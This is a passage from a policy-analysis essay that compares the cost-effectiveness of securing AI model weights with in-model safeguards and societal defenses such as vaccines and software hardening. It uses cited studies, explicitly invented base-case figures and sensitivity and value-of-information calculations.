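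This objection is serious for the AI-only ratio but barely affects the total, because nobody chooses natural viruses to evade our defenses. If a third of AI-aided attackers chose agents that vaccines can't stop, the ratio for all AI-aided attacks would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, while the ratio for all outbreaks would fall from 6.7 to 6.6. For deliberate attacks, it makes sense to favor defenses that don't depend on identifying the pathogen, such as respirators and clean air. Millett and Snyder-Beattie likewise recommend broad-spectrum tests and treatments over ones designed for a single pathogen.

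### What happens if we count extinction?

Including even a tiny risk of extinction can change the result more than every other input combined. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that humanity could otherwise keep a population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years, so extinction would cost about 10¹⁶ years of life. They estimate its probability in three ways:

- An informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100.
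- The risk of a pandemic from research on dangerous pathogens, multiplied by a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would lead to extinction. They call this last figure "somewhat arbitrary".
- The pattern of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks, extended to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people.

They then divide the $250 billion cost of better health systems by the years of life it would save.

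| Risk that the spending reduces | Cost per year of life saved | Cost if future years count for less (5% discount rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that kill 1 to 10 people | $25 million to $250 million | – |
| Disasters that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people | $250,000 to $2.5 million | – |
| Extinction, based on the survey | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Extinction, based on laboratory research | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
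| Extinction, based on past attacks and wars | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that health spending in rich countries is usually reasonable at under $100,000 per year of life saved. Without discounting, all three extinction estimates fall well below that threshold. With a 5% discount rate, only the survey-based estimate does, and it is the most subjective of the three.

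The same values would dominate the estimate for AI theft. Suppose theft adds a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of extinction, an invented figure that nobody could distinguish from zero. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the expected loss is 8 lives a year, or about $10 million. If we count 10¹⁶ years of life, at 50 years per life, the expected loss is equivalent to 200,000 lives a year, or $260 billion, which is more than a third of the expected loss from all natural pandemics.

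It is reasonable to care about future generations and to take extinction seriously even when its probability is small. But the enormous value at stake multiplies the benefits of both biodefense and weight security, so it doesn't automatically favor biodefense. The ranking depends on which one removes more extinction risk per dollar. A vaccine program that prevents millions of ordinary deaths might do very little against a pathogen designed to evade vaccines. Weight security might also do very little if the attacker could use another model.

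## How much harm does cyber hardening avert for its cost?

Rewriting 100 million lines of widely used software in a safer programming language might cost $100 million and avert $200 million to $2 billion in losses from cyberattacks. The range is wide because nobody knows how much cyberattacks cost or how many attackers would find another way in.

Cyber hardening means making computer systems harder to break into or easier to restore after an attack. Like vaccine capacity, it lowers r, the share of all harm that remains.

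### A model of losses from cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the economic loss from nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs (OC1) to spying on a weapons maker by a leading state (OC5). Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of victim and a method. The expected yearly loss is

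**attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

The first estimates are for a baseline in which AI gives attackers no useful help. In the paper's fully worked example, ten-person gangs (OC3) break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in web-facing software. They steal data, encrypt files and demand a ransom.

A gang has to complete a series of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hacking tactics. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier steps having worked.

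| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Getting in through the software flaw | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Finding the important systems | 85% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting valuable data | 90% |
| Staying in contact with the malicious code | 90% |
| Sending the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% |
| **All nine steps** | **6.4%** |

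With 10 gangs making 200 attempts each, 128 attacks succeed in a year. Each costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery and lost business, so the expected loss is $102 million a year.

The inputs are rough. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of gangs by multiplying about 700 ransomware groups worldwide by the estimated shares that are large enough, attack companies of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through software flaws. The result is 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

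### What AI adds to the losses

Murray and colleagues then link these factors to two AI benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains real software flaws that companies paid people to find. They ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones.

Nine human experts did this for the ransomware scenario, discussing their answers between two rounds of estimates. Because so many estimates were needed, the researchers also had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, and used its answers for all nine scenarios.

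A Bayesian network, a diagram showing which variables depend on which, combines the answers. The benchmark score determines the likely range of each factor. A computer then draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values to get a yearly loss, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible losses.

The AI models of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The expected loss fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues suspect that these decreases are partly an artifact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off some of the worst outcomes.

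The table compares the most likely value of each factor for ransomware attacks on smaller companies, based on the simulated experts' answers. The totals in the last two columns are calculated by multiplying the paper's values, as in its baseline calculation.

| Factor | No useful AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
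| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Yearly loss | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

By this calculation, the AI of late 2025 multiplies the loss by 2.5, and AI that solves every task multiplies it by almost 6. These factors are only a rough guide, because Murray and colleagues warn against combining most likely values this way. Their random sampling gives a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion a year in the first case and $30 million to $2.9 billion in the second.

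Better success rates account for most of the first increase in this table, but the largest factor varies across the nine scenarios and is never the number of attempts per attacker. AI helps attackers most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final disruption.

No single factor explains most of the uncertainty, so better data on the number of gangs, for example, would narrow the range only a little. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage, than about the chance that each step succeeds.

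The human experts also expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten, so the table may be far too optimistic. The table is also dated, because the best model in the study solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, while OpenAI's models of late 2026 took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardened test network in every completed run. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but the structure is still useful for working out what a defense would do.

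### Adding a hardening measure

Murray and colleagues leave out how defenders might respond to AI. A hardening measure is easy to add to their model, though, because it lowers either the chance that one step of an attack succeeds or the damage the attack causes. The next table applies invented effects to the $102 million baseline.

| Measure | What changes | Yearly loss | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|
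| Filter that blocks attacks on web software | Chance of getting in falls from 60% to 30% | $51 million | $51 million |
| Second proof of identity at login | Chance of gaining administrator rights falls from 70% to 50% | $73 million | $29 million |
| Tested backups kept offline | Recovery cost falls by a third | $75 million | $27 million |
| All three | All of the above | $27 million | $75 million |

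Halving the chance that any one step succeeds halves the total loss, so a defender should choose the step that is cheapest to make harder. The three savings, calculated separately, add up to $107 million, which is more than the total loss, because the benefits overlap as they do with security and vaccines.

Many companies could still adopt basic defenses. Murray and colleagues cite surveys in which 34% of medium-sized companies and 87% of large ones required a second proof of identity, and only 34% of UK businesses kept a backup physically separate from the internet.

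The table assumes that every company adopts the measure. If only some do, the result depends on whether attackers can tell which ones. Murray and colleagues estimate that an attempt takes about five days of one person's work on average and that there is no shortage of vulnerable companies, so the size of a gang's staff limits how many attacks it can attempt. If half of all companies fix their web software, a gang can scan the internet for the other half and attack just as often. The fix helps the companies that make it, but total losses may barely fall.

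Ransomware gangs can't easily see from outside whether a company has good backups, so they waste some of their time on companies that can recover without paying. This makes the crime less profitable and helps companies without backups too. A government should give extra weight to this kind of protection, and to fixes in shared software that reach nearly everyone.

Protecting companies one at a time is also expensive. If a second proof of identity cost $100 a year per company and 10 million companies adopted it (invented figures), the program would cost $1 billion a year. Stopping only the 10 gangs in this scenario couldn't save that much, so whether the program is worth buying depends on the losses from all the other attacks it would stop.

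### How much do cyberattacks cost?

Individual incidents can be very expensive. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the US think tank CSIS, lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and $19 million from a law firm in 2026. A data breach at the credit company Equifax cost $221.5 million in the short term and $575 million to $700 million in legal settlements. The company also had to spend at least $1 billion on court-ordered security improvements.

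Adding up such figures doesn't give the cost to society. The $1 billion is spending on hardening, so a cost-benefit analysis of hardening shouldn't count it as damage. Legal settlements move money from one party to another. So did North Korean hackers' theft of $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, although most governments would consider North Korea's gain an additional harm.

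Surnow thinks the reported costs of ransomware beyond the ransom are probably too low. Victims have reasons to keep quiet, and the companies that publish averages use different samples. Murray and colleagues found that three security companies reported average ransom payments of about $550,000, $1 million and $2.73 million for 2024 and 2025. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean 160,000 attempts per hacker that year, so the count probably included every automated scan or email.

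Murray and colleagues cite $813 million in ransoms paid worldwide in 2024. In their scenario, the total loss is about five times the average ransom, after allowing for victims who don't pay. If that ratio holds everywhere, ransomware costs roughly $4 billion a year. They also cite estimates that cybercrime as a whole costs hundreds of billions, at least 25 times as much. Both figures could be roughly right, since cybercrime includes fraud and many other offenses, but a hardening program could look wasteful or extremely cheap depending on which we use.

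Average losses calculated from a few quiet years could also be much too low, because they miss rare disasters. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) points out that the WannaCry attack and the Heartbleed flaw each cost billions of dollars. The estimates by Murray and colleagues leave out deaths too, although an attack on a power grid or hospital can kill people.

### What rewriting software costs

Many serious flaws come from the programming languages C and C++, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. IFP says these memory errors cause around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. The language Rust rules out most of these errors before the program runs. Companies have rarely rewritten old software in Rust because the work took years of skilled labor, but AI has made it much cheaper.

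The most detailed example comes from GitHub, a software hosting company, which used AI agents to rewrite the software behind its Copilot coding assistant as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the engineer who did most of the work estimated it took about $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of his own time, and that a whole team would previously have needed one or two years. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) says the project took about 14.5 weeks, with automated testing and human review.

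| Project | Lines of code | Cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Copilot software | 800,000 new lines | $120,000 for AI | 15 cents |
| Bun, a tool for running JavaScript | 535,000 old lines | $165,000 for AI | 31 cents |
| The Great Refactor (proposed) | 100 million old lines | $100 million in total | $1 |

The Bun figures come from Willison (2026) and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Anthropic, whose AI did the rewrite, says the new version has about a million lines. The rewrite therefore cost about 17 cents per new line, close to GitHub's price.

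Bun is the better example for security, because its developers wanted to get rid of memory errors. GitHub wanted faster software that was easier to build into other programs, and its old language, TypeScript, already prevented most memory errors.

IFP proposes a nonprofit that would use AI to rewrite important open-source libraries, which are free code that many programs share. Volunteers maintain many of these libraries and can't afford to rewrite them. At Bun's price per line, the AI bill for 100 million lines would be $31 million. That would leave $69 million of a $100 million budget for engineers to check the new code and persuade people to use it, which is close to IFP's plan to spend about 70% on expert staff.

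But Bun may have been unusually easy to check, because its test suite makes a million separate checks on the program's behavior. A small volunteer project is unlikely to match that. Engineer's Codex says AI agents tend to miss an old system's undocumented behavior. Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, calls it dangerously naive to think that a few engineers with AI can modernize millions of lines in months. The Bun rewrite shows that they sometimes can, at least for half a million lines with good tests, but it is weaker evidence about a bank's or hospital's custom software.

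Hospitals and utilities also have to replace equipment, which AI hasn't made cheaper in the same way. If 5,000 hospitals each spent $2 million on new equipment that lasted ten years (invented figures), the program would cost $10 billion and would have to avert $1 billion of harm a year to break even, before discounting. The Great Refactor costs a hundredth as much because many organizations can share the same rewritten library.

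### Is the rewrite worth $100 million?

IFP expects the Great Refactor to save about $2 billion, or 20 times its cost. IFP assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. Avoiding one vulnerability therefore saves $27,000 on average (0.005 × $4.8 million + $3,000).

To reach $2 billion, the rewrite would have to remove roughly 70,000 memory errors. The code would contain that many if it had about one vulnerability per thousand lines and 70% of vulnerabilities were memory errors. The proposal doesn't give this number. If there were only a tenth as many vulnerabilities, the ratio would be 2.

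The estimate also seems to assume that everyone adopts the new code and that attackers don't switch to other methods. If half of users adopt it and half of the attackers it blocks find another way in (both figures are made up for illustration), savings fall to about $500 million, or five times the cost.

We can check this by starting with total losses instead of counting vulnerabilities. This calculation covers only ransomware:

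| Step | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that start with a software flaw | 29% | Survey cited by Murray and colleagues |
| Those flaws that are memory errors | 70% | IFP's figure for C and C++ code |
| Those errors that are in the rewritten libraries | 10% | Invented |
| Users who adopt the new code | 50% | Invented |
| Blocked attackers who don't find another way in | 50% | Invented |
| **Share of ransomware losses averted** | **0.5%** | Product of the above |

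Half a percent of $4 billion is $20 million a year. Over ten years, that is $200 million before discounting, or twice the cost. If AI raises ransomware losses by a factor of 2.5, as in the earlier table, the benefit rises to five times the cost. Counting espionage and sabotage would raise it further. But the 70% is probably too high here, since much web software isn't written in C or C++.

A ratio between 2 and 20 is good, but the lower end leaves little room for error. A sensible first step would be to rewrite a few of the riskiest libraries, for perhaps $5 million, and measure how many vulnerabilities disappear and how many users switch. IFP already suggests tying funding to milestones.

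The main alternative to the rewrite is to find and fix flaws individually. Surnow reports that companies using Anthropic's Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities within a month of its release. At IFP's price of $3,000 each, fixing 10,000 would cost $30 million. If IFP's implied number of errors is right, the rewrite would cost about $1,400 per memory error removed, and nobody would have to find each error first. But AI is also making individual fixes cheaper, and a fix changes much less code than a rewrite, so it is less likely to break something.

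### Slow updates, old machines and stolen passwords

A safer version of a program helps only after people install it. Murray and colleagues cite a UK government estimate that 10% of devices may still lack an update four months after its release. According to IFP, critical infrastructure often runs outdated software because newer versions may not be compatible or because operators fear disrupting a working system. Some old machines can't run new software.

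Delays in installing updates have become much more dangerous, so faster updates are worth much more than they used to be. Surnow says the time between the public disclosure of a flaw and a working attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install an update that is available on the day of disclosure. At the 2018 speed, it would have been safe well before the attack existed, but at the 2026 speed it is exposed for 28.5 days. Cutting the delay to 15 days reduces its exposure to 13.5 days, a 53% reduction.

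Small companies will find this hardest. Surnow notes that Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 50 organizations and later to about 200, mostly large multinationals. She suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties could scan small companies' networks without giving them the model. This could be a cheap form of societal defense, because one team can check many companies, but someone still has to install the fixes.

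If a machine is too old to update, its owner can disconnect it from the internet or limit which other machines can reach it. This doesn't fix the machine's security flaws, but it can lower the chance that an attacker reaches the machine or spreads from it. It also costs less than replacing a hospital scanner that still works.

The most serious limitation of better software is that many attacks don't need a software flaw. If 29% of ransomware attacks start with one, the other 71% start with something else, such as a stolen password or a deceptive email. AI raised losses the most in the scenario of phishing by amateurs, which depends on tricking an employee into paying a false invoice. Perfect software wouldn't prevent that, but requiring someone to confirm new bank details by phone might.

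A balanced hardening program would therefore include staff procedures, login protection and backups as well as better code. Backups are especially useful because they reduce the damage no matter how the attacker got in, but they don't stop a gang from demanding money to keep stolen data secret.

### Attackers who never stole a model

Hardening, unlike weight security, also works against attackers who never stole a model, and the ransomware example shows how much this matters. We assume that open-weight models give gangs the abilities in the "late 2025" column of the earlier table, and that a stolen frontier model gives them those in the last column. As before, we also assume that criminals have a 5% chance of stealing a model each year and that open-weight models catch up after six months.

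| Losses that count as a benefit | Expected loss per year | Averted by halving the chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks in the scenario | $260 million | $130 million |
| Losses that AI adds | $160 million | $80 million |
| Losses from theft, if the stolen model becomes public | $8 million | $4 million |
| Losses from theft, if one gang keeps the model | $0.3 million | $0.15 million |

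A measure that costs $50 million a year is clearly worth buying if we count all attacks, but clearly not if we count only those that theft makes possible. A government should count all attacks, as with vaccines, unless it would buy the measure anyway.

Hardening could compare less favorably when the attacker is a state. Murray and colleagues include scenarios in which states cut off electricity, in one case to about a million customers. In their simulated expert forecasts, the AI of late 2025 couldn't help much with the sophisticated attacks this requires, but a model able to solve every benchmark task probably could. A stolen frontier model could therefore account for a larger share of the harm than it does in ransomware attacks. Power companies also have many of the old systems that are hardest to update, so hardening those systems is likely to be slower and more expensive than rewriting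 a shared library.

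## Which spending comes out ahead, and which numbers decide it?

In the invented example below, weight security comes out ahead, with a benefit-cost ratio of 3.6 against 3 for both in-model and societal defenses. It no longer does if it can't stop states from stealing weights, or if people can do much more harm without stealing anything. If the main harm from a theft is the loss of a strategic lead, security's ratio is more than five times that of societal defenses.

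### The base case

All of these inputs are invented, and all amounts are per year.

| Source of harm | Chance | Harm added | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by non-state attackers | 5% | $200 billion | $10 billion |
| Theft by a state | 20% | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Other routes | – | – | $20 billion |
| **Total** | | | **$50 billion** |

In the formula r(mT + B), T is therefore $30 billion and B is $20 billion. The next table shows what each defense does if a government buys only that one.

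| Defense | Cost | Effect | Loss averted | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | $5 billion | Non-state theft falls to 1%, state theft to 10% | $18 billion | 3.6 |
| In-model defenses | $1 billion | m falls from 1 to 0.9 | $3 billion | 3 |
| Societal defenses | $5 billion | r falls from 1 to 0.7 | $15 billion | 3 |

Security and societal defenses together avert $27.6 billion, less than the $33 billion sum of their separate benefits. Security cuts T to $12 billion, which leaves only $32 billion for societal defenses to reduce, and they avert $9.6 billion of it.

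This overlap reduces the value of in-model defenses the most. Once the government has bought the other two, in-model defenses avert only another $840 million but cost $1 billion, so they are no longer worth buying. The best package in the base case is security plus societal defenses, which leaves a residual risk of $22.4 billion.

### How realistic are the inputs?

These round numbers make the arithmetic easy, but some are far from the estimates in earlier sections.

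The $5 billion security budget is plausible in size, since it would pay for a 5% premium at about 12 one-gigawatt data centers. But nobody knows whether that much money would cut state theft to 10%, which is close to what the stricter version of SL5 would achieve.

The estimate of $200 billion in harm per non-state theft may be much too high. The biodefense estimates imply about $18 billion, even if the thief always publishes the weights. Using this lower figure reduces the ratios to 2.1 for security, 2.1 for in-model defenses and 2.5 for societal defenses, which puts societal defenses ahead. But the $18 billion leaves out hacking and attacks by organized groups, so the true harm could be higher.

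For in-model defenses, the assumed effect is probably too large and the assumed cost may be too high. Using the middle estimates for biology, an m of 0.85 for criminals and 0.98 for states, would lower the ratio from 3 to 1.9. But running the filter costs perhaps $1.7 million, so most of the assumed $1 billion cost would have to be lost sales or lost usefulness. If a filter cost $1.7 million in total and still averted $3 billion, its ratio would be over 1,700. The developer should buy it, but couldn't get the same return on another $1 billion, because there is only one set of training data to filter.

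Societal defenses may also be less effective than the base case assumes. The vaccine program described earlier costs $7.4 billion a year and cuts pandemic losses by about 6.4%. The base case assumes a 30% cut in all harm for $5 billion. A mix of cheaper measures might do better than vaccine factories, but no study has shown a 30% cut at that price.

### Changing one assumption at a time

| Case | Expected loss | Security | In-model defenses | Societal defenses |
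|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $50 billion | **3.6** | 3 | 3 |
| Security stops no state theft | $50 billion | 1.6 | **3** | **3** |
| Other routes cause $60 billion, and each theft adds half as much harm | $75 billion | 1.8 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| State theft costs $400 billion in lost strategic lead, which the other two defenses can't reduce | $110 billion | **9.6** | 1 | 1.8 |

**If security stops no state theft**, the harm it averts falls from $18 billion to $8 billion, all of it from criminals and insiders. Security is still worth buying at that level. This case may be the closest to current practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitments.

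A government could also discourage states from stealing model weights. *AI Security Priorities* gives the example of committing in advance to sanctions. If such a threat lowered the chance of state theft from 20% to 18%, it would avert an expected $2 billion of harm a year in the base case, or $8 billion if theft meant losing a lead worth $400 billion.

**If other routes cause more harm**, societal defenses gain because only they reduce that harm (B). The case in the table combines two changes, since easier access to similar models would both raise B and reduce what a thief gains. Either change alone would put societal defenses ahead. They lead by 5.4 to 3.6 if B is $60 billion and theft harm is unchanged, and by 2.1 to 1.8 if theft harm is halved and B is unchanged.

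The results depend even more on which other harms we count. The base case includes only harm from AI, and the vaccine program averts $3.2 billion of it, a ratio of 0.4. Adding the $712 billion expected loss from natural pandemics raises the program's ratio to 6.6 but leaves the ratio for weight security unchanged.

**If the harm is a country losing its technological lead**, only security helps, because a vaccine can't restore that lead. The ranking depends much more on the kind of harm than on its size. Even if the lead is worth only $100 billion, security comes out ahead by 3.6 to 1.8, and it stays ahead of societal defenses as long as the lead is worth more than $10 billion.

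But that result also depends on security working against states. If it doesn't, security's ratio is 1.6 however valuable the lead is, slightly below the 1.8 for societal defenses. Someone who wants to protect a national lead therefore has the most at stake in whether SL5 works.

### How easily does the ranking change?

The next table shows how far one input has to move from its base value before societal defenses overtake security.

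| Input | Base value | Societal defenses overtake security if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of state theft after security | 10% | Above 13% |
| Harm through other routes | $20 billion | Above $30 billion |
| Harm added by a non-state theft | $200 billion | Below $80 billion |
| Harm added by a state theft | $100 billion | Below $25 billion |
| Cost of security | $5 billion | Above $6 billion |
| Cut in all harm from societal defenses | 30% | Above 36% |

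A cost overrun of just over 20% would change the ranking, and no one has published prices for the security levels that are close to that accurate. The ranking is least sensitive to the harm from state theft, which would have to fall by three quarters to change it.

The ranking matters less if there is enough money for both. In all four cases, security is still worth funding once societal defenses are funded, and vice versa.

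| Case | Ratio of societal defenses, bought after security | Ratio of security, bought after societal defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Security stops no state theft | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| More harm through other routes | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Lost strategic lead | 1.3 | 9.1 |

A government that believed these inputs should buy both in every case if it had $10 billion a year. With $5 billion, it would have to choose between them based on which case it believed.

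### How uncertain are the results?

The expected loss from theft is a product of several uncertain numbers, such as how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Suppose there are five such factors, all independent and lognormal, each with a 90% range whose top is ten times its bottom.

If all five factors reached the same end of their ranges together, the result would span a factor of 100,000. That is extremely unlikely for independent factors, because some high values will usually offset some low ones. On a logarithmic scale, the width of the combined range is the square root of the sum of the squared widths. Each factor covers one power of ten, so the product covers √5, or about 2.24, powers of ten. Its 90% range therefore spans

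**10^√5 ≈ 170**

If the median loss were $50 billion, the range would run from about $4 billion to $660 billion. At the low end, no $5 billion program could pay for itself. The average would be about $170 billion, 3.4 times the median, because a few very bad outcomes raise it. Multiplying five "most likely" values can therefore seriously understate the expected loss.

The range is wider if errors in the factors are positively correlated, as when an analyst who overestimates the number of attackers also overestimates their skill. If the logarithms of every pair of factors have a correlation of 0.5, the top of the product's 90% range is about 7,500 times the bottom. Murray and colleagues account for such correlation in their model of cyberattacks by drawing all the factors in each simulated result from the same expert's estimates.

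Experts' ranges may also be too narrow. Someone who disagrees strongly with equally informed colleagues should usually be less confident. Murray and colleagues tested whether each of their nine experts gave wider ranges for estimates further from the group average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted for disagreement. The group average could itself be wrong.

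We can be more certain about how the options compare than about the totals, because factors that two options share cancel out. If every harm in the base case were ten times as large, the ratios would be 36, 30 and 30, and the order would stay the same. It would also stay the same if, as in Ord's point about expensive inference, high running costs halved the harm from both stolen and open-weight models. The ratios would then fall to 1.8, 1.5 and 1.5. The choice between options therefore depends partly on the relative sizes of T and B, although we still need to estimate the total harm to decide whether to buy any of them.

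If two options each depend on five factors and share three of them, their comparison depends on the other four, two from each option. Its 90% range then spans a factor of 10^√4, or 100, which is only a little narrower than the factor of 170 for one option alone. If they share four factors, the range spans a factor of about 26. Security and societal defenses share fewer factors than security and in-model defenses do, because B affects only the benefit of societal defenses.

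We can estimate how confident to be in each ranking by assuming that the true comparison could differ from the calculated one by this much.

| Case | Option ahead, security against societal defenses | Chance it is really ahead, if the comparison's 90% range spans 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | Security, 3.6 to 3 | 55% |
| Security stops no state theft | Societal defenses, 3 to 1.6 | 67% |
| More harm through other routes | Societal defenses, 4.5 to 1.8 | 74% |
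| Lost strategic lead | Security, 9.6 to 1.8 | 88% |

With a lead of 3.6 to 3, the order is only slightly more likely to be right than a coin toss. Even a lead of more than five to one leaves about a one in eight chance that the order is wrong.

### Which measurement would help most?

Suppose a government has $5 billion for either security or societal defenses, and is unsure about four things. Each has two possible answers, taken from the cases above:

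- Security either halves the chance of state theft or has no effect on it.
- State theft causes either $100 billion of misuse or a $400 billion lost lead.
- Other routes cause either $20 billion or $60 billion of harm.
- Each theft does either the full amount of harm or half as much, including any lost lead.

The answers to the four questions give 16 combinations. For each question, we can make eight comparisons that hold the other three answers fixed and check whether changing this one changes which purchase is better.

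The last column of the next table shows how much more harm the government would avert, on average, if it knew the answer before spending the money. The average treats all 16 combinations as equally likely, which is another invented assumption.

| Question | Comparisons in which the answer changes the better purchase | Value of knowing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does security stop states? | 5 of 8 | $4.1 billion a year |
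| Is the state harm misuse or a lost lead? | 3 of 8 | $3.4 billion a year |
| How much harm comes through other routes? | 1 of 8 | $2.4 billion a year |
| How much harm does each theft add? | 1 of 8 | $1.3 billion a year |

The most useful thing to measure is whether security stops states from stealing model weights. Without knowing this, the government should choose societal defenses, which avert an average of $16.5 billion in harm, compared with $15.4 billion for security. If it learned that security works, it could switch to security and avert an average of $24.8 billion. Otherwise, it would stay with societal defenses. Security is the better purchase in five of the eight combinations where it works and in none of the eight where it doesn't.

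The value of learning whether security halves theft by states depends on how uncertain the answer is. If there were only a 10% chance that it does, learning the answer would be worth about $0.8 billion a year instead of $4.1 billion.

No outside test can fully imitate a leading state's operation, but in this example a test that gave the right answer 80% of the time would still be worth $2.3 billion a year. The government should act on a positive result from any test that is right more than 56% of the time.

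AI Security Priorities gives some support for spending on better tests. It asked 14 workshop participants to rate the importance of possible projects and seven other experts to rate the effort each would take. It then calculated cost-effectiveness as

**average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))**

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks by expert testers) | 18.0 | 1.27 |
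| Tamper-proof hardware module for weights | 35.5 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing, which protects weights and other data while chips are using them | 42.7 | 0.02 |

Protective hardware may be a good investment despite these scores. The formula lowers the scores of projects that take more effort or that many groups are already working on. Writing a specification takes far less effort than developing a chip, where "effort" includes coordination and technical difficulty as well as money. The importance scale is also extreme, with 100 points for the top rating and 10 for the next. Several of the paper's contributors work at Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest.

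The ranking covers only AI security projects, so we can't use it to judge whether weight security is a better investment than vaccines. But it suggests that a good test of security could be cheap compared with the security being tested.

Some uncertainty will remain whatever anyone measures. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan illustrate this with two forecasts in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The outcome was already determined, and further observations settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it mostly depends on events that haven't happened yet.

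Money for measurement should go mainly to tests of security, trials of in-model defenses and better tracking of open-weight models. Testing can probably show whether a particular security system has a serious hidden flaw, but more forecasts are unlikely to settle much about whether a foreign leader will order a theft next year.

### Brundage: protect the weights of the most important models

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that stopping state attackers is hard but sometimes worth it. Some of the people he calls "security doomers" think it is impossible, and others think it would slow research too much to be worthwhile. The first view matches the case in which security stops no state theft, and the second implies that security costs far more than $5 billion.

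Brundage agrees that companies can't protect everything. He expects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would be too expensive, because a researcher can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights are easier to protect because the files are huge and almost nobody, including most researchers, needs direct access to them. A data center could let questions and answers through while strictly limiting everything else.

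He compares weights to the private keys that protect internet commerce. Billions of people rely on these keys every day, and some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe. This supports the idea that something can be both widely useful and well protected. But a private key is tiny and does a simple job, whereas a model has to run on thousands of complicated chips, which gives an attacker many more ways in.

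Brundage's aim is to make stealing weights much more expensive than recreating them. This standard is modest for a cheap model but becomes very demanding as training costs rise. If a training run costs $200 million, theft has to cost well over that. If it costs $2 billion, theft has to cost more than twice the $1 billion that RAND allows for an OC5 operation. A state may also pay more than the training cost to get the model sooner.

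His view needs three inputs to be favorable:

- **Security has to stop a good share of state theft.** In the base case, it has to bring the yearly chance down from 20% to 13% or less to match societal defenses.
- **Stolen weights have to give the thief something other routes don't.** Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate what distillation can do, and expects that attackers will still want the actual weights in some cases.
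- **Security can't slow research much.** He considers this the main cost, ahead of hardware and staff.

The last condition could be the hardest to meet. The earlier estimate was that each 1% of lost productivity costs a one-gigawatt research site $85 million a year. Slowing work at ten such sites by 10% would therefore cost another $8.5 billion a year, and the ratio for security would fall from 3.6 to 1.3. A slowdown of just over 1% would put societal defenses ahead. Brundage says a company couldn't accept a 50% slowdown, because no leading developer is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor.

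He proposes sharing the costs. Governments and philanthropists could pay for better confidential computing and for free software that lets staff use a model without copying its weights. Suppose $2 billion of the $5 billion is development work that five companies could share. Each would then pay $3.4 billion, and the ratio would rise from 3.6 to 5.3. Sharing doesn't reduce the slowdown in research in the same way, because the restrictions affect every company that adopts them.

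Brundage wants the strictest protection only for some models. This makes his position easier to defend, because the developer could keep serving its other models as usual. It also means his argument doesn't support paying much more for security at every data center.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan: build up resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defense against AI risks and must become central. They favor a broad mix of defenses and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Resilience in this sense largely overlaps with societal defense.

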